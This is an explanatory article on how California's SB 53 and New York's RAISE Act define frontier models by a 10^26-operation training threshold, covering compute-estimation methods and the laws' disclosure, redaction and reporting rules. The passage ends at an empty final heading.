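# What US State Frontier AI Transparency Laws Make Public About Training Scale

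## How the scale of a training run is measured

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest AI models to publish safety documents. Both laws define these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to publish the number of operations, so outsiders have to estimate it from other figures to judge where a model stands relative to the threshold.

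The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A large language model consists of a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The parameters start at random values. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. According to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026),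 the largest models have trillions of parameters, and training repeats this adjustment over trillions of words.

Pre-training is the long training run over broad data. Post-training follows, and has two parts. The model is fine-tuned on selected examples, and it also goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and the software reinforces the good ones.

The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. As Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains, this is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that the computer stores as a sign, some digits and an exponent. Training compute is the total number of such operations in the training of a model. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed. FLOP is a count.)

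The number of operations counted in a training run depends on the conventions used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of training compute, sets out its conventions in *Estimation*. It counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, so a developer that counted it as one would get half the total for the same run. It also counts operations on shorter, less precise numbers the same as operations on longer ones.

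### Estimating compute from size and data

When a developer states how large a model is and how much text went into it, one multiplication gives the answer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. If the developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens count each time.

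Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over.

The shortcut is only approximate. For the original transformer, the 2017 Google model from which today's language models descend, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third too much. Most of the gap comes from parameters that serve as a lookup table for words and require almost no arithmetic. These tables are a small share of a very large model, so the error shrinks. The shortcut also leaves out the operations needed to compare each token with all the others, and this undercount grows with the length of the text that the model handles at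 once.

Sparse models can lead to larger errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the blocks of parameters, called experts, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. If a model has 2 trillion parameters, with 100 billion active per token, and is trained on 40 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Someone who knew only the total parameter count would get 4.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

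### Estimating compute from chips and time

The other route ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A real run achieves only a share of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

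Utilisation is usually the least certain term. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, so the 29 days could be anywhere from 23 to 39. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who wrote out both formulas for estimating compute, recommend assuming 30% for language models but are uncertain which rate is best. Data are scarce. When Epoch AI analysed what drives the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

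Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision and 1.513 × 10^15 at 8-bit for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed. An outsider who does not know the format can therefore be off by half from this alone. For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers the count from parameters and tokens when it has enough information for both methods.

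### What the estimates leave out

Neither formula works well for reinforcement learning. The token count that a developer publishes normally covers only pre-training text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own answers, which are often long, and each takes computation whether or not the model learns from it. Generating text also uses less of a chip's capacity than training does. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, with even lower values in their appendix. A chip-hour of post-training therefore represents fewer operations than a chip-hour of pre-training.

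Whether a compute total includes post-training matters more than it did a few years ago. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training, where the returns were better at the time. Published totals do not all treat post-training the same way. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a separate column from training compute, while Denain and Wu include all post-training in what they call the final run.

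Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the standard measure as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system, which excludes failed runs, small-scale experiments and abandoned models. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

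### The training-scale checklist

Eight figures would help readers judge whether a model was trained with more or less than 10^26 operations, if developers published them. The worked values below assume H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

| Published figure | What an outsider can calculate |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute | The distance from 10^26, with no estimating |
| Parameters | Operations per token; with the token count, total compute (active parameters only, if the model is sparse) |
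| Training tokens | With parameters, total compute; alone, the size at which a model would cross the line (417 billion active parameters for 40 trillion tokens) |
| Chips or chip-hours | From chip-hours and chip type, total compute (10^26 takes about 69 million H100-hours); from a chip count alone, only operations per day |
| Duration | With a chip count, the chip-hours; alone, nothing about scale |
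| Cost or energy | Approximate chip-hours, and from them compute |
| Post-training share | A correction to an estimate from pre-training data: 8 × 10^25 becomes 1.14 × 10^26 if post-training made up 30% of the total |
| Scale relative to an earlier model | Total compute, if the earlier model's is known |

Training compute can be estimated from a run's cost and the rental price of chips. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and at those prices a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between about $104 million and $208 million. Developers tend to describe costs loosely, which makes the estimates imprecise. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its model of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly a factor of ten. More usefully, the company also said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced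 on his weblog, that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

Epoch AI estimates energy use by multiplying the chip's rated power (700 watts for an H100) by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. By this method, the 100,000-chip cluster draws about 138 megawatts and uses about 96 gigawatt-hours in its 29 days, assuming it runs at full power throughout. The same calculation in reverse converts a published energy figure into chip-hours.

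When a developer reports compute as a ratio to an earlier model, the resulting figure is only as accurate as the one for the earlier model. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24. But Inflection had already reported 10^25 for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much and recorded 10^25.

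### Why researchers track compute, and how the figures disappeared

Researchers care about training compute because, over the past decade, models trained with more of it have generally performed better. The relation is regular enough that forecasters extrapolate from it, but it is far from exact. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some people suspect its algorithms are weaker.

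Training compute is most useful for telling apart the possible causes of a jump in ability. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved so sharply on earlier models. One possible cause was a larger training run than the trend would predict. The analyst could not find reliable compute estimates for recent models, so left this question open. The answer would help predict whether later models will keep improving as quickly.

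Developers once published enough information for outsiders to work out how much compute a training run used. Google's 2017 transformer paper gave the architecture, the batch size and the number of training steps, so Epoch AI can count the operations. In 2020 OpenAI announced that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days), or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP on Epoch AI's assumptions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP rests on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run.

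By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP of compute. It lists one, Inflection-2, as having compute reported directly by its developer. For seven more, it could estimate compute from their parameter and token counts, and none of those seven came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

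When details are missing, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate an undisclosed model's compute from its scores. In trials on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1 because they do much of their work while answering, so their scores may relate to training compute differently. Many of the models that outsiders now know least about are reasoning models.

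### Current estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a little under five times the GPT-4 estimate, or about one year's growth at that rate. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, which is equivalent to 10^26 operations in about six days.

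At least one estimate exists for the closed models of 2026. Internazionale gives just under 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and says its figures are estimates because the large companies do not share details of their training. *AI Loops 101*, by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), cites the New York Times for the same number. If this estimate and the one for GPT-4 are both right, the training compute of OpenAI's flagship models grew about threefold a year between March 2023 and September 2026, more slowly than Epoch AI's trend for the frontier as a whole.

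The reported hardware allows a partial check of the estimate. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (PC Gamer, 2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as the company's newer Grace Blackwell chips. At H100 speed and 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would need 289 days to reach 10^27. Blackwell chips are roughly two and a half times as fast at the same precision, which cuts the time to about four months. That is a plausible length for a training run, but the estimate cannot be confirmed this way without a published duration.

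Estimates of this kind have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives its most secure entries a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, compared with a factor of ten for those it calls likely and 31 for speculative ones. A likely estimate of 2 × 10^26 therefore has a 90% interval from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27. Astra, at nearly ten times the threshold, would still be above or close to it even with a tenfold error. For a model within a few multiples of 10^26, an outside estimate is often too imprecise to show whether the laws' definition covers it.

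## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, written by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, on 29 September 2025. The main part of the bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not require developers to report training compute to the public or the state (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

### Which models and developers the act covers

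The act defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations is a frontier model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to exceed the threshold. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

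A company can therefore be a frontier developer from the first day of a training run, based on its plans, but the model becomes a frontier model only when the operations total more than 10^26.

Most of the act's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. It added that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold at the time. Because there was no official list of covered models, these estimates were the best public evidence of the act's reach.

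### How the act counts compute

Section 22757.11(i) of California's Business and Professions Code sets the training compute threshold and defines what counts toward it. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

Take the model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, whose pre-training took 9.6 × 10^25 operations. After pre-training alone, it falls outside the act. If the developer then spends 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, the total becomes:

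9.6 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26

The model is now a frontier model, although reinforcement learning made up only about 5% of the total compute. If the developer had stopped at 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25 and the model would not have qualified. Two products built on the same base model can therefore differ in legal status. To determine that status, an outsider would need to know how much compute went into reinforcement learning, the stage that the standard formulas estimate least accurately.

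Training after release also counts toward the threshold. Suppose the developer keeps updating the 9.9 × 10^25 version, using 10^24 operations a month. After one month the total is exactly 10^26, which is not enough because the act requires more than that. After the second month the total exceeds the threshold, and the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the updated version, though it does not have to announce that the model passed the threshold.

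### What the definition leaves unsettled

The counting rule is a single sentence, and several common kinds of computation are hard to place under it.

The rule covers the "original training run" but does not mention preparing the data, so it is unclear whether the operations used to generate synthetic data count. Developers often use one model to write text for training another. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would need roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to write 10 trillion tokens. If those operations count, they would raise the total for a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations to 1.01 × 10^26, bringing it under the act. The operations used to generate answers during reinforcement learning more clearly count, since the rule names reinforcement learning and generating answers is part of it.

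The rule is also unclear about failed and abandoned runs. The words "original training run" suggest the run that produced the model, which would match Epoch AI's practice of leaving out failed runs and experiments. But developers sometimes find a fault partway through a run, go back to a saved copy from a week earlier and continue from there. The rule does not specify whether to count the computing from the discarded week, which was part of the run but contributed nothing to the finished model.

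SB 53 does not specify whether a combined multiply-and-add counts as one operation or two, so a developer could report 9 × 10^25 operations for a training run that Epoch AI would put at 1.8 × 10^26.

The threshold is hardest to apply when more than one model is involved, as in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that the student can rival the teacher's abilities with far less training compute. A developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and release a student trained with 4 × 10^25. The student would exceed the threshold only if the teacher's operations counted towards its total. The law's wording probably excludes them, because it counts operations used to modify a preceding model, and a student is usually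 a separate model. Curl suggests that the state may have to include them to prevent evasion, but concedes that this would blur the line between models and be difficult to trace.

A similar question is whether companies that fine-tune someone else's open-weight model must count the compute used to train the base model. Curl reads the act as apparently requiring this, which could bring in companies far from the act's target. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, and if it fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. If the base model's compute didn't count, AI application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could release products close to the frontier with little oversight, as long as they built on open-weight models.

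The problem is worse when a base model's training compute is unpublished. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's, so, as Curl observes, a company building on Qwen may not know whether its model has crossed the threshold, and regulators would not know either. The company may then be unable to determine its obligations.

Curl prefers to count compute cumulatively but apply the term "frontier developer" only to companies with a substantial AI development business. California's Department of Technology could recommend such a change in its yearly review of the definitions, but only the Legislature could make it. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still listed the question of which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the act.

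### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

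1. Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
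7. Protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft or tampering
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Putting internal governance in place to make sure that staff carry out these processes
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

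Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

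A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

None of these 21 items is a figure on the training-scale checklist, but some cover related subjects, as the comparison below shows.

| Checklist figure | Closest item in the act | What the item covers |
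| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Capability thresholds | What the model can do |
| Parameters | Protection of model weights | How the developer secures the parameters |
| Training tokens | Languages supported | What text the finished model can handle |
| Chips or chip-hours | None | – |
| Duration | Release date | When the model became available |
| Cost or energy | None | – |
| Post-training share | Criteria for a substantial modification | When a change requires a new report |
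| Scale relative to an earlier model | Criteria for a substantial modification | When a change requires a new report |

The act lets each developer decide whether to refer to compute in its framework, for example by treating a model as substantially modified once further training has raised its compute by some percentage. Even such a rule would disclose the percentage but not the total compute.

The developer does not have to state that a model exceeds 10^26 operations either. Only frontier models require a transparency report, but publishing one often will not reveal that a model is over the threshold, because the developer can include the required information in a larger document such as a system card or model card. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the bill, developers typically published such cards when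 they released a model, with widely varying detail. They can also publish cards for models below the threshold. Unless a card is labeled as a report under SB 53, readers cannot tell from it whether the developer was complying with the act or publishing voluntarily.

A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, but SB 53 does not require them to repeat any of it in the framework or the transparency report.

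### Omissions, redactions and false statements

Under the act, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices, and faces no consequence if it doesn't.

Developers may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

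These conditions apply only to information that a developer redacts from a document. A developer that never puts a compute figure in its transparency report does not have to explain the omission or retain the figure under the rule. If it included the figure and then redacted it, readers would learn that the figure existed and why the developer had withheld it. A developer that wants to keep its training compute private therefore has good reason to leave the figure out from the start.

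The rule on false statements is also narrow. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about implementing or complying with its framework. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

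Suppose a large developer announces that a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train when the real number was 2 × 10^26. This is on its face a claim about the size of a training run, so it might not violate the rule in itself. It could be a violation if the developer used the number to play down the model's dangers, or if its framework required extra tests above a certain amount of compute and the developer claimed to have followed it. If the developer relied on the false number to avoid publishing a transparency report, the missing report would be the violation.

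The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover them. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. A company with $300 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish the seven-item report, but would face no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so.

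Enforcing the compute test requires someone outside the company to find out how much compute it used. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Singer and colleagues describe the approach behind the act more favourably, as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims about risks and safety practices. On training compute, the act's text supports the critics, because it does not require any agency to collect or check the number.

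Employees are the most likely source. The act bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the law. This protection covers people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster, and so knows how many operations a model's training took, may not be covered, but could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves intact.

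### What goes to the state in confidence

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations, use it for years in its own research, and never publish a report on it. The company's framework would have to explain how it handles the risks of in-house use, but only in general terms.

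Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. Within the agency, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Frontier developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved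 in-house use of a model.

Section 22757.13(f) exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from in-house use and reports by protected employees from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The Legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year, and the Attorney General must produce one on employee reports. Either body can also pass individual incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

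The act does not require the confidential documents to contain any of the eight checklist figures either, though a developer might mention training compute in a risk summary. Under the federal order that President Trump revoked, the government would at least have learned which models had crossed 10^26 operations, but California's officials may have to estimate this, as outsiders do.

### SB 1047 and the California Report

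Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, would have given the scale of training a larger role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the earlier bill covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and make their records public in redacted form, and the Attorney General could have requested the unredacted versions. Operators of computing clusters would have had to evaluate whether customers intended to train a covered model. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for repeat offences.

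To impose such a penalty, the state would have had to establish the cost of the training compute, and an analyst can estimate the number of operations from that cost. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous.

After the veto, he convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach and did not endorse any bill.

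The report discussed training figures as a way to decide which models a law should cover. In a passage the committee quoted, it rejected relying on a single threshold. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 operations as its default test but lets the regulator consider other measures. Several of these are on the training-scale checklist: number of parameters, size of the data set, cost or duration of training, and energy consumption. The report also noted that possible thresholds differ in how easily outsiders can verify them.

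Its case for transparency rested on other information. The passages that the Legislature's analysts quoted call for openness about risks, developers' measures against them, and tests before release. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors matched its safety protocols, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections to passages in the report. They also traced some elements of the protocols to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on their openness. They brought up compute to argue that the 10^26 test would spare smaller companies.

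### The drafts of 2025

None of the Legislature's analyses of the 2025 drafts lists a duty to publish training compute. Until July, SB 53 dealt with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener announced the addition of the disclosure rules in a 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *California SB 53*, dates the Assembly's four amended versions to 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

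The draft of 8 July would have made much more information public than the final act. According to the committee's July analysis, developers would have had to publish the results of their risk assessments, how much time and access they gave outside testers, and their reasons for deploying a model despite a catastrophic risk. Their assessments of risk from in-house use would also have been public. The draft applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, but did not require the developer to publish the count.

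The committee's own amendments in July required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold of capability, not of training scale. They also introduced yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. An auditor might have seen compute records if a protocol referred to them.

The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of the 2 September draft lists one provision that could have created an independent record, a requirement that operators of computing clusters obtain specified information about their customers. The provision may be left over from an analysis of the earlier SB 1047, since it closely resembles the rule in that bill and the committee's analyses of SB 53 do not mention it. The enacted text has no such rule.

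By the time of the committee's September analysis, opponents had won several concessions. Legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They had also moved assessments of risk from in-house use out of the public documents and into the confidential summaries. The analyses give no reason why no draft required compute figures, but Wiener's office stressed that companies could redact their published safety protocols to protect their intellectual property.

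Another concession made the missing figure more important. Under the July draft, a company that had once trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it deployed, whatever the model's size. To check whether a report was missing, outsiders would have needed to know only that the company had crossed the threshold once. The final act requires reports only for models that are themselves above the threshold, so outsiders now need the compute figure for each model.

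## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. That version defined covered models partly by training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final version uses California's definitions. Neither version requires developers to publish training compute, but the final one creates a public list of large frontier developers, which SB 53 does not.

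### The version of June 2025

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the June version covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. It also covered distilled models, meaning smaller models trained using a frontier model or its output to have similar or equivalent capabilities, if their compute cost exceeded $5 million. The law's duties applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

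The $100 million cost test would have excluded almost no models that passed the compute test. At the chip-rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, a training run of 10^26 operations costs at least $104 million. The cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If the price per operation fell by half, a run of 10^26 operations could cost as little as $52 million, and a developer paying that price could use about 1.9 × 10^26 operations before the law applied.

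The $5 million test covered much smaller models. At the same prices, $5 million buys between 2.4 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The distilled student model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, which probably escapes SB 53, would have cost roughly $42 million to $83 million to train, so the June version would have covered it if its capabilities were close enough to its teacher's. The June version therefore addressed the distillation problem that Curl raised about SB 53, although developers and the state could have disagreed over what counts as "similar" capabilities.

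The total-spending test would have excluded some companies that had trained frontier models. For example, a company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $20 million to train would not have been a large developer.

None of this would have made a spending figure public. Large developers had to publish a safety and security protocol, and a second guide with the same title, Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, lists what it had to contain:

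- protections against critical harm
- cybersecurity measures
- testing procedures
- compliance requirements specific enough for a reader to tell whether the developer had followed them
- an account of how the developer would meet its obligations
- the senior staff responsible for compliance

The list mentions computing once, in a requirement that testing procedures cover what might happen if someone ran the model with more computational resources. That requirement concerned the use of a finished model and was unrelated to the cost of training it.

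A reader could have inferred at most that a company required to publish a protocol had spent more than $100 million on training compute. At Denain and Wu's prices, that sum buys between 4.8 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The compute test already implied more for an ordinary model, at 10^26, so the cost test would have added nothing to an estimate of a training run's scale.

### The rewrite

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had proposed replacing it with the exact wording of California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators accepted California's text as the base but negotiated some measures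 that went further.

| | June 2025 version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled model | More than $5 million in compute cost | No separate test |
| Developers with the most duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for training frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates |
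| Casualties that define the gravest harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Main public documents | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework, and a transparency report for each model |

Replacing the spending test with a revenue test changes which companies must publish the most. A start-up that spent $400 million training frontier models and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the June version. Under the final text, it is an ordinary frontier developer, so it must publish a basic transparency report on each frontier model it deploys, but it does not have to register or have a framework.

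Revenue is also easier to check than training spending, because listed companies publish their revenue every year, while few developers say what they spend on a training run. Outsiders can now use financial reports to apply the revenue test, but the law's other test, training compute, is as hard to apply as before.

### What the final act makes public

The final text of the RAISE Act is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It defines a frontier model with the same threshold as California's law and the same sentence on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it leaves open the same questions about synthetic data, discarded work and distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's therefore don't have to include any of the eight figures on the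 training-scale checklist either.

The bill's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and state that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. Training compute would be a natural thing to disclose, since it is the only measurement of a model that the act uses. Yet if one developer trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and another used 10^27, the disclosures the act requires would not reveal the difference.

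New York's act differs from California's mostly in what the state receives. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and members of the public can report suspected incidents too. Large frontier developers must submit the same quarterly summaries on in-house use as in California, but the office that administers the act must agree to any other schedule. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the act also exempts reports on in-house use.

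From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. It can add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, unless this would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report could include the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, for example, if the office learns it. Figures for individual models are less likely to appear, because a developer could claim them as trade secrets.

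Unlike SB 53, New York's act has no section protecting employees who report violations. It leaves other laws in force, so an employee who tells the state how large a training run was must rely on whatever protection those laws give.

As in California, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, and for the same kinds of violation. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

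### The disclosure statement

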